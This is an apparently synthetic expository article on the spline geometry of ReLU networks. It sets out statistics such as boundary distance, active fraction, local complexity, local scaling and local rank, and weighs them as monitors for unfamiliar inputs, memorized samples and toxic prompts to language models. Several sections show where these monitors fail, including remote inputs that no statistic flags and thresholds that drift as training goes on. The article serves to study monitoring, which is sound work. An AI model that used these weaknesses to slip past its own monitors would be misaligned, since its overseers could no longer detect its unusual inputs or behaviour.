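# Spline-geometry features as monitoring signals for out-of-distribution inputs, memorized samples and toxic prompts

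## How a neural network divides its input space into regions

Spline-geometry features are numbers that describe how a neural network behaves near a given input. In a large class of networks, the weights divide the space of possible inputs into many regions, and within each region the network multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. This division is called the partition. Without labels, these features can measure how close an input is to the edge of its region, how many regions lie nearby, or how much the local matrix stretches space. Researchers have proposed them as warning signals for inputs unlike the training data, training items that a model has memorized, and toxic prompts to a language model.

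### Units, boundaries and regions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies a simple function, called the activation function, to each entry of the result. Each entry belongs to one unit, or neuron, and the number that enters the unit's activation function is its pre-activation. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the most widespread activation function. ReLU(z) = max(0, z) leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero.

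A unit in the first layer with weight vector w and bias b has pre-activation w·x + b for an input x. The points where this equals zero form a hyperplane, which is a line if the network has two inputs, a plane if it has three, and in general a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The unit is on and outputs w·x + b on one side of the hyperplane, and is off and outputs zero on the other. The hyperplane is perpendicular to w and lies at a distance of |b|/‖w‖ from the origin, so training shifts and turns it by changing w and b.

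A layer has many units, and their hyperplanes cross. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which units are on and which are off for it, and the inputs that share a pattern make up one region. Inside a region every ReLU acts either as "copy" or as "erase", with no change from point to point, so the whole network reduces to a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant):

f(x) = A_ω x + b_ω for every x in region ω.

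The literature calls ω a linear region, although the map on it is affine. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, who wrote a program that draws exact partitions, give the matrix and the constant in closed form. For a network with one hidden layer of weights W and biases b, followed by output weights V without a bias, the formulas are

A_ω = V D_ω W and b_ω = V D_ω b,

where D_ω is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. A deeper network adds one more W and one more D for each layer. The input affects the local map only through the pattern of ones and zeros.

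A region with a constant activation pattern can differ from one with a constant affine map. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that two neighbouring patterns may produce the same map, for instance when a later layer is entirely off and erases the difference. Such coincidences are rare for almost all choices of weights. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, assume they do not occur, as does most of the field. Under this assumption, the two kinds of region are the same.

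### A toy network

A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, and three ReLU units with pre-activations x1, x2 and x1 + x2 − 1. Its output is f = h1 + h2 − 2h3, where h1, h2 and h3 are the units' values after ReLU. The three boundaries are the two coordinate axes and the line x1 + x2 = 1.

Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, recall the classical result that m lines divide the plane into m(m − 1)/2 + m + 1 regions if no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. Three such lines therefore make 7 regions. The first two lines cross and make four regions. The third meets them at two points, which split it into three segments, and each segment cuts an existing region in two. Three units have 2³ = 8 conceivable patterns, but one never occurs. For example, if the lines are x = 0, y = 0 and x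 + y = 1, no point has x and y both negative and x + y greater than 1.

| Units on | Where | Local map f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| none | x1 < 0, x2 < 0 | 0 |
| 1 | x1 > 0, x2 < 0, x1 + x2 < 1 | x1 |
| 2 | x1 < 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 < 1 | x2 |
| 1, 2 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 < 1 | x1 + x2 |
| 1, 3 | x2 < 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | −x1 − 2x2 + 2 |
| 2, 3 | x1 < 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | −2x1 − x2 + 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | −x1 − x2 + 2 |

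At the point (0.9, 0.4), the pre-activations are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, so all three units are on. The output is 0.9 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.7, and the local map −x1 − x2 + 2 gives the same number. The point (0.4, 0.3) also has output 0.7, but there the third unit is off and the local map is x1 + x2. Raising x1 slightly lowers the output at (0.9, 0.4) and raises it at (0.4, 0.3). A monitor that uses the partition can distinguish these two inputs even though their outputs are identical.

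### The network as an affine spline

A spline is a continuous function made of polynomial pieces. If every piece is affine, the function is an affine spline, which extends the idea of a graph made of straight segments to many dimensions. The toy network is an affine spline because its affine pieces agree where they meet. For example, the maps x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2 + 2 both equal 1 on the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1.

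Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) built a general theory on this observation in *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*. They start from the fact that a ReLU unit outputs the larger of two affine functions, the constant 0 and w·x + b. Taking the maximum selects the right piece for each input, so the regions don't have to be specified in advance. Leaky ReLU, absolute value and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values in an image network, also take a maximum of affine functions. Layers that combine these functions with linear operations, including convolutions, are affine splines. A chain of affine splines is also an affine spline, so the description is exact for networks built from these layers, however large they are.

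The partition is hard to handle because it can have so many regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives 2^N as an upper limit on the number of regions for N hidden units. Hanin and Rolnick proved that when a network has many more units than inputs, the average number of regions for random weights has a much lower upper limit, roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. Depth does not raise this limit. They also trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and counted regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space. The count began near half the square of the number of units, about 1,800 for three layers of 20, and changed little during training.

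That is modest for a slice, but not for the full space. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a single layer of 60 units in general position over 784 inputs makes 2^60 regions, about a billion billion. *REALM* (2026), a method that derives simple local models from activation patterns, merges regions into larger groups because the exact partition may contain many tiny ones. A list of the regions that training images occupy would thus make a poor monitor, since an ordinary new image may well fall in an unlisted region. Computing the regions exactly is also slow. On two-dimensional slices, Humayun and colleagues needed 134 seconds to find 132,000 regions of a one-layer network with 1,000 units, and about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Practical proposals therefore use a few statistics to summarize the partition around an input.

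These statistics may carry information about the data. Humayun and colleagues trained the same architecture on a simple outline and on a convoluted one, and the convoluted outline produced a visibly finer partition. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, found that regions containing data points tend to have more neighbours than empty ones. However, training shapes the partition only through errors on the training inputs. The partition far from those inputs is a by-product, so an unfamiliar input is not guaranteed to land in a region with unusual statistics.

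### How depth folds the boundaries

The boundary of a unit in a later layer is a hyperplane in the space of that layer's inputs, but it bends in the original input space. Within each region, the boundary is found by substituting the earlier layers' local map into the unit's equation. This map differs between regions, so the boundary is straight within each region but can change direction from one to the next. Hanin and Rolnick showed that it can bend only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, it bends at every such meeting.

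Suppose we add a second-layer unit with pre-activation f(x) − 0.5 to the toy network. Its boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0.5. In the triangle between the axes and the diagonal, this is the segment x1 + x2 = 0.5. At (0.5, 0) the segment meets the horizontal axis, where unit 2 switches off, and the boundary turns straight down along x1 = 0.5. Beyond the diagonal, the boundary has a second piece, x1 + x2 = 1.5, which also bends at both axes. This single unit's boundary therefore has two disconnected parts and four bends in total. It splits six of the seven regions in two, making 13 regions. Gaines and Bi work through an example with the same counts, in which the bent boundary closes into a ring.

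Montúfar and colleagues explain the doubling as folding. The combination h1 + h2 − 2h3 gives the same value to points whose coordinates add up to 0.5 and points whose coordinates add up to 1.5, as if the positive quadrant were folded along the diagonal. A boundary in the folded space therefore appears twice in the original input space. Each further layer can fold the space again, and for suitable weights the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

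### Hard and soft partitions

The exact theory does not hold for the many current networks that use smooth activation functions. ReLU multiplies its pre-activation z by a gate that is either 0 or 1. The Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU, introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), uses a gradual gate: GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) treats Φ(z) as the probability that z exceeds a random threshold. Fixing the threshold at zero gives ReLU, and other threshold distributions give other common activations.

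A ReLU unit assigns each input to one side of its hyperplane. In *From Hard to Soft*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) replace this hard assignment with a probability for each side and average the two affine pieces, weighted by those probabilities. For a ReLU unit, the pieces are 0 and the pre-activation z, and the "on" side has probability e^z/(1 + e^z), so the average is z·e^z/(1 + e^z). This is the sigmoid-gated linear unit, a smooth activation already in use as SiLU and closely related to GELU. As the assumed noise shrinks to zero, the soft partition becomes the ReLU partition. They also observe that a hard assignment discards information about how certain the assignment is, which depends on the input's distance from the boundary.

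For a smooth network, the matrix of derivatives at x replaces A_ω. It gives the effect of a small step only to first order, whereas the ReLU map is exact until the step crosses a boundary. With GELU in place of ReLU, the toy network's output at (0.9, 0.4) falls from 0.7 to about 0.63, and its slopes in the two input directions change from −1 and −1 to about −0.41 and −0.66. The slopes change much more than the output because all three pre-activations are close to zero. If each pre-activation were ten times larger, the output would be 7.01 with GELU and 7 with ReLU.

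Small pre-activations are common. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) notes that GELU and ReLU differ only within a few units of zero, but also that pre-activations tend to follow a roughly standard normal distribution. About 68% of standard normal values lie between −1 and 1, and at z = 1 GELU gives 0.84 where ReLU gives 1. A hard partition is therefore an approximation for a GELU network, and its accuracy varies from input to input.

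Most language models are transformers, which alternate feedforward layers with attention, an operation that mixes information between tokens (words or parts of words) and is not piecewise affine. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that the spline analysis does not fully cover transformers, though it does apply to networks used as their building blocks. In a transformer, the partition divides the space of vectors that enter a feedforward layer, one vector for each token. The gated layers of many recent models require a modified analysis.

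### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

A monitor computes a numerical score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Positives are the inputs it should catch, such as toxic prompts, and all other inputs are negatives. Any partition statistic can serve as a score once we specify whether high or low values are suspicious.

The main alternative is a probe, which is a small, often linear classifier that developers train on a model's internal activations using labelled examples. In the toy network, the activations are (0.9, 0.4, 0.3) at the point (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3, 0) at the point (0.4, 0.3). The network's output is the same for both points, but a probe that computes h1 + 2h3 − 1 and flags positive results scores them 0.5 and −0.6, so it flags only the first.

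ROC-AUC evaluates a score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. If three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.3, the positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the ROC-AUC is 83%. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, use ROC-AUC and running time to compare their detectors with six publicly available toxicity classifiers.

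A deployed monitor has to use one threshold, usually one that produces few false alarms. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that trigger an alarm, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that do. TPR at a fixed FPR is the share of positives the monitor catches when its threshold is set to produce that FPR. With 1,000 negatives and 100 positives, an FPR of 1% means ten false alarms. If 40 positives score above the threshold that produces those ten false alarms, the TPR at 1% FPR is 40%.

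The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a tenth of the negatives score above every positive and all other negatives score below every positive. The ROC-AUC is then 90%, but the monitor detects no positives at 1% FPR. The choice of threshold matters even more when positives are rare. If 1,000 of a million inputs are positive, a monitor with a TPR of 40% at 1% FPR raises about 10,400 alarms, of which only 400 are correct.

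## Statistics that describe the partition around a point

Boundary distance, active fraction and local complexity are computed from the units' pre-activations. Local scaling and local rank are computed from the matrix A_ω of the region that contains the input.

In the worked examples, the toy network's three hidden units are its outputs. At (0.9, 0.4), where all three units are on, the local matrix has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). At (0.3, 0.3), the third unit is off, so the third row is (0, 0).

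### Boundary distance

Boundary distance is the distance from an input to the nearest hyperplane at which a unit switches on or off. For a single layer it is

d(x) = min_k |w_k·x + b_k| / ‖w_k‖,

where k runs over the units. The division matters because a pre-activation is not itself a distance. If a unit's weights and bias all grow tenfold, its pre-activation grows tenfold too, but its hyperplane stays where it was.

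At (0.9, 0.4), the pre-activations are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. Dividing them by the lengths of the weight vectors (1, 1 and √2) gives distances of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.212, so d = 0.212. At (0.3, 0.3), the distances are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.283, so d = 0.283. The diagonal is the nearest boundary to both points.

For deep networks, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) replaces w_k with the gradient of the unit's pre-activation with respect to the input. The formula stays exact because a region is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality per unit, so the distance from a point in the region to its boundary is the distance to the nearest of the corresponding hyperplanes.

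At (0.9, 0.4), the second-layer unit from the previous section has pre-activation f(x) − 0.5 = 0.2, with gradient (−1, −1). Its boundary is 0.2/√2 = 0.141 away, so adding this unit lowers d from 0.212 to 0.141. Distances in a layer's own input space are different quantities from distances in the original input space. In the three-dimensional space of the hidden units' values, the same unit's hyperplane is 0.082 away.

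For one layer, computing the statistic takes almost no extra compute because the forward pass has already produced the pre-activations. The deep version needs a gradient for every unit.

The typical size of d depends on the number of units in the network, n. Hanin and Rolnick proved that with random weights the average distance is at least a constant divided by n. In their fully connected MNIST networks, the average stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n throughout training. A threshold chosen for one architecture therefore does not carry over to a larger one.

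On average, these distances were similar for real MNIST training and test images and for 10,000 random points drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of each MNIST pixel. This could make the distances less useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, because the random points don't look like digits. The distances may still differ for individual inputs.

### Active fraction

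The active fraction is the share of a layer's units that are on:

a(x) = (number of units k with w_k·x + b_k > 0) / (number of units).

The active fraction a is 1 at (0.9, 0.4) and 2/3 at (0.3, 0.3). Balestriero and colleagues use an equivalent form, the mean sign m, which averages +1 for each unit that is on and −1 for each unit that is off. Since a = (1 + m)/2, m is 1/3 at (0.3, 0.3). In a language model, each token has its own active fraction in each feedforward layer.

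This statistic ignores which units are on. In three regions of the toy network, two of the three units are on, so these regions get the same score even though their local maps all differ. In a layer of 60 units, about 10^17 conceivable patterns have exactly half the units on, and all of them get the same score.

Computing the active fraction only requires counting signs. Balestriero and colleagues timed a set of features built only from active fractions and boundary distances. For a Llama language model with 7 billion parameters, computing the features took an average of 0.061 seconds per prompt for all layers and 0.005 seconds for the first three. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it took 0.22 seconds for all layers and 0.008 seconds for the first three.

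### Local complexity

Local complexity is the number of linear regions that meet a small neighbourhood of a point x. *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold* (Humayun, Amara and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, uses an ℓ1 ball as the neighbourhood. This is the set of points x + c_1v_1 + … + c_Pv_P with |c_1| + … + |c_P| < r, where v_1, …, v_P are perpendicular unit vectors and r is the radius. In two dimensions it is a diamond.

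Because exact region counts are so slow, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, count boundaries instead:

1. Draw P random perpendicular directions.
2. Place two corners along each direction, at x + rv_p and x − rv_p.
3. Send all 2P corners through the network.
4. In each layer, count the units whose pre-activation is positive at some corners and negative at others.

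A hyperplane cuts the ball exactly when the ball has corners on both sides of it, so the count of boundaries is exact for the first layer. The ball is distorted by the time it reaches later layers, and the images of its corners only approximate its true shape. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the distortion stayed low for radii up to 0.014 but grew almost exponentially with depth for larger radii. Most of the 2024 experiments use P = 25 and r = 0.005.

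The toy network shows how the numbers of boundaries and regions can differ. With r = 0.35 and directions along the axes, the diamond around (0.9, 0.4) crosses only the diagonal, giving one boundary and two regions. The diamond around (0.3, 0.3) crosses both axes, but the axes meet outside it, so the two boundaries create three regions instead of four. Turning this second diamond by 45 degrees changes the count because it then misses both axes and crosses the diagonal. The estimate depends on the random directions as well as on the point.

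The estimate counts a first-layer unit when its boundary is closer to the point than r times the largest absolute cosine between the unit's weight vector and any of the P directions. For 25 random directions in the 784 dimensions of MNIST, that cosine is typically about 0.08, so the estimate counts only boundaries within about 0.08r of the point, a much smaller distance than r.

Humayun and colleagues checked the method against cases with known answers. In a random 50-layer network without biases, every layer's hyperplanes pass through the origin of that layer's input space, and the method found all of these hyperplanes using only two directions. For a trained MNIST network, the boundary count followed the same trend over 20 checkpoints as the exact region count from the SplineCam program. In a random network with biases, the count fell as the neighbourhood moved away from the origin, which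 gives some reason to expect low complexity at remote inputs.

Patel and Montúfar use the name "local complexity" for a different quantity. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the biases and measure how much boundary surface there is, on average, per unit of volume near x. Leaving out units that cannot affect the output, this density is approximately

f(x) = Σ_k E[ ‖∇z_k(x)‖ · ρ_σ(z_k(x)) ],

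where z_k is the pre-activation of unit k, ρ_σ is the normal density centred on zero, and E averages over the noise. Their local complexity is the average of f over the data, so it describes a network and a dataset, whereas f describes a single point. With σ = 0.2, the toy network has f = 1.19 at (0.9, 0.4) and f = 1.68 at (0.3, 0.3). The order matches the counts of one and two boundaries, but f has no sharp cut-off at a radius.

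Local complexity describes how often the network's slope changes near a point. It is easy to confuse with input sensitivity, which is the size of the local slope, or how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input. Doubling a network's output weights doubles its sensitivity but doesn't move any boundaries, so local complexity stays the same.

Sensitivity and local complexity are still related. Patel and Montúfar proved that, apart from small error terms, the average gradient norm (a measure of sensitivity) multiplied by a factor cannot exceed their measure of local complexity. The factor is smaller when later layers can amplify changes more. In MNIST networks initialized with twice the usual weight scale, sensitivity and complexity fell together late in training. At the usual scale the correlation broke down, and sensitivity sometimes rose while complexity fell. Patel and Montúfar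 attribute this to growing amplification in the later layers. A monitor that needs sensitivity should therefore measure it directly.

### Local scaling and output density

The local matrix turns a small sphere of inputs into an ellipsoid. Its singular values σ_1, σ_2, … are the factors by which it stretches the sphere along the ellipsoid's axes. Local scaling is the sum of their logarithms,

ψ = Σ_i log σ_i,

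over the singular values that are not zero. If the matrix flattens no direction, this equals log √det(AᵀA), the logarithm of the factor by which the map changes volume.

At (0.9, 0.4), the matrix AᵀA has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and eigenvalues 3 and 1. The singular values of A are therefore √3 and 1, so ψ = log √3 = 0.549, and the map enlarges areas by a factor of 1.73. At (0.3, 0.3), both singular values are 1 and ψ = 0.

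Because ψ leaves out zero singular values, it can fail to distinguish a map that collapses a region from one that preserves areas. At (0.5, −0.2), only the first unit is on, and the map collapses a two-dimensional region onto a line. The singular values are 1 and 0, so ψ is 0, the same as at (0.3, 0.3), where the map preserves areas.

Much of the interest in ψ comes from generators, networks that turn a random vector z, called a latent, into an image or another data item x. Suppose the latents have density p_Z. A tiny patch of volume V around z holds probability p_Z(z)·V. The generator maps this patch to one of volume e^ψ·V. If no other latents land there, the new patch holds the same probability, so the output density is

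p_G(x) = p_Z(z) / e^ψ, which gives −log p_G(x) = ψ − log p_Z(z).

If the latents are uniform, p_Z is constant, and ψ equals the negative log-density of the output up to a constant. For latents uniform on the unit square, the toy network produces a density of 1 below the diagonal and 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 above it. Humayun and colleagues (2025) compared ψ with a density estimate from samples of a small generator and found the expected inverse relation.

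Both conditions are necessary. The generator must be injective, meaning that no two latents give the same output. For example, if G(z) = |z| with z uniform between −1 and 1, the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere, so ψ = 0 and the formula gives a density of 1/2. The true density is 1, because two latents map to each output.

The assumption of uniform latents is more questionable in practice, since many generators draw z from a standard normal distribution. Then −log p_Z(z) is ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant. The latents (0.9, 0.4) and (30, 40) lie in the same region of the toy network and have the same ψ, but ‖z‖²/2 is 0.485 for the first and 1,250 for the second. Here ψ captures none of the difference in how rare the two outputs are.

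### Local rank and local intrinsic dimension

Local rank measures how many directions survive the local map. Divide each singular value by their total to get shares α_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j. Then

ν = exp(−Σ_i α_i log α_i),

the exponential of the entropy of the shares. If m singular values are equal and the rest are zero, ν is exactly m. Unequal values give a lower, fractional number.

The shares at (0.9, 0.4) are 0.634 and 0.366, so ν ≈ 1.93. At (0.3, 0.3) the shares are equal and ν = 2. At (0.5, −0.2) only one direction remains and ν = 1, so local rank detects the flattening that ψ misses. Multiplying the matrix by ten leaves ν unchanged but raises ψ by log 10 for each remaining direction.

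Patel and Montúfar define local rank as an ordinary matrix rank, averaged over the data. In practice, they count the singular values above a small cut-off. This count can differ greatly from the value the entropy formula gives. For singular values of 100 and 1, a cut-off of 0.5 gives a rank of 2, while the entropy formula gives 1.06.

Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which data or model samples can vary near a point. Unlike local rank, which is a property of a map, it is a property of a set of samples. If the inputs to the toy network vary only along a short line through (0.9, 0.4), the outputs also form a line and have a local intrinsic dimension of 1. But ν is still 1.93, because the matrix covers every input direction, including those in which the inputs don't vary. The ordinary rank of a generator's local matrix matches the local intrinsic dimension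 of its outputs if the latents fill the latent space and no other part of that space maps to the same place.

Local intrinsic dimension and local rank are also estimated differently. Humayun and colleagues describe a method by Stanczuk and colleagues for estimating local intrinsic dimension with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The method adds noise to an image many times and uses the model to find the directions that lead back towards likely images. It assumes that these directions are perpendicular to the surface on which the images lie. If 784-pixel images have 770 such independent directions, the local intrinsic dimension is 784 − 770 = 14. Humayun and colleagues caution that this assumption may fail for imperfectly trained models and for very complex datasets. Their own local rank doesn't need the assumption because it uses the singular values of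 the network's derivatives.

### Remote points with ordinary statistics

Suppose the toy network's training data all lie in the unit square, so the points (30, 40) and (0.1, 40) are far outside the training data. The table compares them with two in-distribution points, using r = 0.35 and axis-aligned directions for the boundary count.

| Point | Boundary distance | Active fraction | Boundaries crossed | ψ | ν |
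|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.212 | 1 | 1 | 0.549 | 1.93 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.283 | 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (30, 40) | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0.549 | 1.93 |
| (0.1, 40) | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.549 | 1.93 |

Active fraction, ψ and ν cannot distinguish (30, 40) from (0.9, 0.4), because all three are constant within a region and both points lie in the same unbounded region. Boundary distance does distinguish them, and the boundary count is also unusually low.

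All five statistics fail to flag the point (0.1, 40) as out-of-distribution. It lies 0.1 from the vertical axis, where the first unit switches off, so its boundary distance is smaller than that of either familiar point. Its other four values equal those of (0.9, 0.4). A hyperplane extends infinitely, so a point can be arbitrarily far from the data and still arbitrarily close to a boundary.

No single statistic in the table measures remoteness, and at (0.1, 40) even the combination fails to detect it, partly because boundary distance keeps only the minimum over the units. The mean distance to the three boundaries, computed from the same pre-activations, is 0.50 at (0.9, 0.4) and 22.6 at (0.1, 40), so using the mean would have revealed that this point is remote. Experiments are needed to determine whether real unfamiliar inputs behave more like (30, 40) or (0.1, 40).

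### Estimating the statistics in large models

The main obstacle to computing ψ and ν is the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives A_ω. The decoder of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, turns a latent of 16,384 numbers into an image of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, so its full Jacobian has almost 13 billion entries.

The 2025 study by Humayun and colleagues therefore uses a random projection. A fixed matrix W with k = 120 perpendicular rows of length 1 compresses the outputs to 120 numbers, and the singular values of WA_ω replace those of A_ω. The researchers also tried deriving W from 50,000 generated samples, but the difference was negligible, so they kept the random version, which requires less computation. Because Stable Diffusion uses smooth activation functions, the results are also first-order approximations.

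Computing local scaling and local rank together for 1,000 Stable Diffusion samples took 3,929 seconds on a TPUv3, a Google machine-learning chip. Both come from the same singular values, so computing the second adds almost no computation. Local complexity took 113 seconds, about 1/35 as long, because it needs only forward passes. In the 2024 study, computing local complexity for 1,000 images with ResNet18, a much smaller image classifier, took about 28 seconds on an RTX 8000 graphics card. At almost four seconds per sample, scaling and rank are too slow to check every output of a busy service. Humayun and colleagues suggest using a smaller k or directly measuring how the network changes the volume of a small ball.

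The projection also reproduces the singular values of A_ω only if the 120 rows of W span all the outputs that A_ω can reach, but the decoder's matrix may well have a rank in the thousands. The estimated local rank cannot exceed 120, however many directions the decoder preserves. Humayun and colleagues plot values between about 118.8 and 119.8 over the steps of image generation, just below this limit.

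A local rank of 119.5 out of 120 means that the projected singular values are almost equal, typically deviating from their mean by about 9%. The estimate of ψ is then within about 0.5 of 120 times the logarithm of that mean. In this setting, ψ mostly tracks how strongly the decoder responds overall to small changes in the latent, so it is close to a measure of sensitivity. It can still be useful for comparing inputs under the same W. The density formula, however, needs all the singular values and assumes uniform latents, and Stable Diffusion's latents are not uniform.

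### How closely the statistics agree

Local scaling and local rank are computed from the same singular values, so some correlation between them is expected. Humayun and colleagues found that the two had very similar spatial patterns in a small diffusion model trained on a dinosaur-shaped set of points in the plane. In Stable Diffusion's latent space they were still correlated, but local rank changed much more abruptly from place to place than local scaling did.

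They also trained a variational autoencoder, a generator that first compresses its inputs, on MNIST. Scaling, rank and complexity showed some linear correlation across images, but the order of the averages for three digit classes was not the same for all three statistics. Images with higher local complexity also had higher reconstruction error, so complexity partly reflected how hard an image was for the model to reconstruct.

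The sign of the relation between complexity and rank depends on the comparison. In the dinosaur model and in Stable Diffusion, places with higher complexity had lower rank. Patel and Montúfar found a strong positive relation in a four-layer network trained on synthetic Gaussian data. Over six runs, the correlation was 0.852 for the second layer, 0.957 for the third and 0.985 for the fourth. However, these correlations compare averages over the course of training, and both averages happened to drop at a similar time, so we cannot infer from them whether the two statistics would rank individual inputs in the same order. On MNIST, they found that local rank changed in a more complicated way during training.

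### Drift during training

The same input can have very different statistics at different stages of training. Hanin and Rolnick followed MNIST networks for 20 training epochs. The distance to the nearest boundary first rose quickly and then fell more slowly, while the number of regions along a line did the opposite. In *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020), Zhu, Lin and Tang saw the same pattern around training points, test points and two kinds of random points.

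In 2024, Humayun and colleagues trained networks for much longer and found a third phase. Local complexity around the data typically falls at first, then rises until the network fits its training set, and then falls again. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the final fall began after about 10,000 steps. At about the same time, the network started to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. The researchers link the final fall to grokking, in which a network begins to generalize or becomes robust long after it has fit its training data.

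During this phase, the partition's boundaries gather near the decision boundary, where the network switches between predicted classes. In one MNIST network, Humayun and colleagues counted regions in four windows of equal area on two-dimensional slices. The two windows at the decision boundary held 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and the two away from it held 33,273 and 32,018. High complexity late in training may therefore indicate that an input is near a decision boundary, whether or not the input is unfamiliar.

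The difference in complexity between training and test points also changes during training. In the fully connected MNIST networks, complexity could be higher around training points during the rise and lower around them during the final fall. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, complexity around training and test points was almost indistinguishable throughout. A rule such as "high complexity means a training point" could thus hold at one checkpoint, reverse at a later one and be useless for another architecture.

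Several later results support the finding of a final fall in complexity. Patel and Montúfar reproduced it with their own definition of complexity on MNIST and, to a more limited extent, on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) reports that complexity and an entropy measure similar to local rank keep falling after the training loss levels off. Humayun and colleagues also saw the pattern in a small GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare.

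Training choices can delay or prevent this fall. Batch normalization, a common component of image classifiers, subtracts the average over the data from each unit's pre-activations, which moves the unit's hyperplane towards the middle of the data. When Humayun and colleagues trained ResNet18 with batch normalization on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising, with no final fall. Training on random labels, which forces a network to memorize, prolonged the rise.

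The evidence on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is mixed. Patel and Montúfar found lower final complexity with stronger weight decay in a network with one hidden layer, and a linear fit to their theoretical bound explained about 70% of the variation. Humayun and colleagues found that weight decay in a convolutional network could make the final fall in complexity come earlier or later, depending on its strength.

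These statistics can change differently during training in generators than in classifiers. In the 2025 study, the complexity of variational autoencoders trained on MNIST dipped early and then rose, with no second fall, while local scaling decreased overall. Adding noise to the training images raised complexity and lowered scaling late in training. Humayun and colleagues conclude that any comparison of the geometry of two separately trained models must account for their training dynamics. A monitor's threshold also needs recalibrating whenever the model's weights change.

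## Detecting unfamiliar inputs to a classifier

An image can be unfamiliar to a classifier in several ways. For a network trained on photographs of animals, random noise is far from the training data in input space because its pixels don't resemble those of any photograph. A sharp photograph of a lorry is closer, but it belongs to a class the network has never learned, so every answer the network can give is wrong. A dark or blurred photograph of a cat still belongs to a known class, and the network may well classify it correctly.

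*Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) notes that research on OOD detection mostly concerns new classes, for which the model should make no prediction. If only the appearance of known classes changes (covariate shift), developers expect the model to generalize. An alarm on a dark photograph of a cat may therefore count as a success in one evaluation and a false alarm in another.

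### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier computes one score s_k for each class k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities e^(s_k) / Σ_j e^(s_j), and the largest of these is the classifier's confidence. The simplest detector flags inputs with low confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this detector fails for inputs that are far enough away. Their argument uses the partition:

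1. The network is piecewise affine with finitely many regions.
2. Every region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A ray from the origin therefore cannot leave a region and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must end in a single unbounded region.
3. In that region, the score of class k at the point αx is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of the local matrix and a_k is a constant.
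4. If no two rows are identical, then for almost every direction x one class has the largest v_k·x. Its lead over every other class eventually grows in proportion to α, so its probability tends to 1.

The toy network shows this if its three hidden units serve as the scores of three classes. At (0.9, 0.4) the scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and the network predicts class 1 with 46% confidence. At (9, 4), which is ten times as far from the origin but in the same region, the scores are 9, 4 and 12, and it predicts class 3 with 95% confidence. At (18, 8), also in that region, its confidence in class 3 is 99.9%.

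The condition on the rows matters. If both coordinates are negative, all three units are off, the local matrix is zero, and the confidence stays at one third however far out the point lies. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. They also point out that dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't help, because the input still reaches the same confidence further away.

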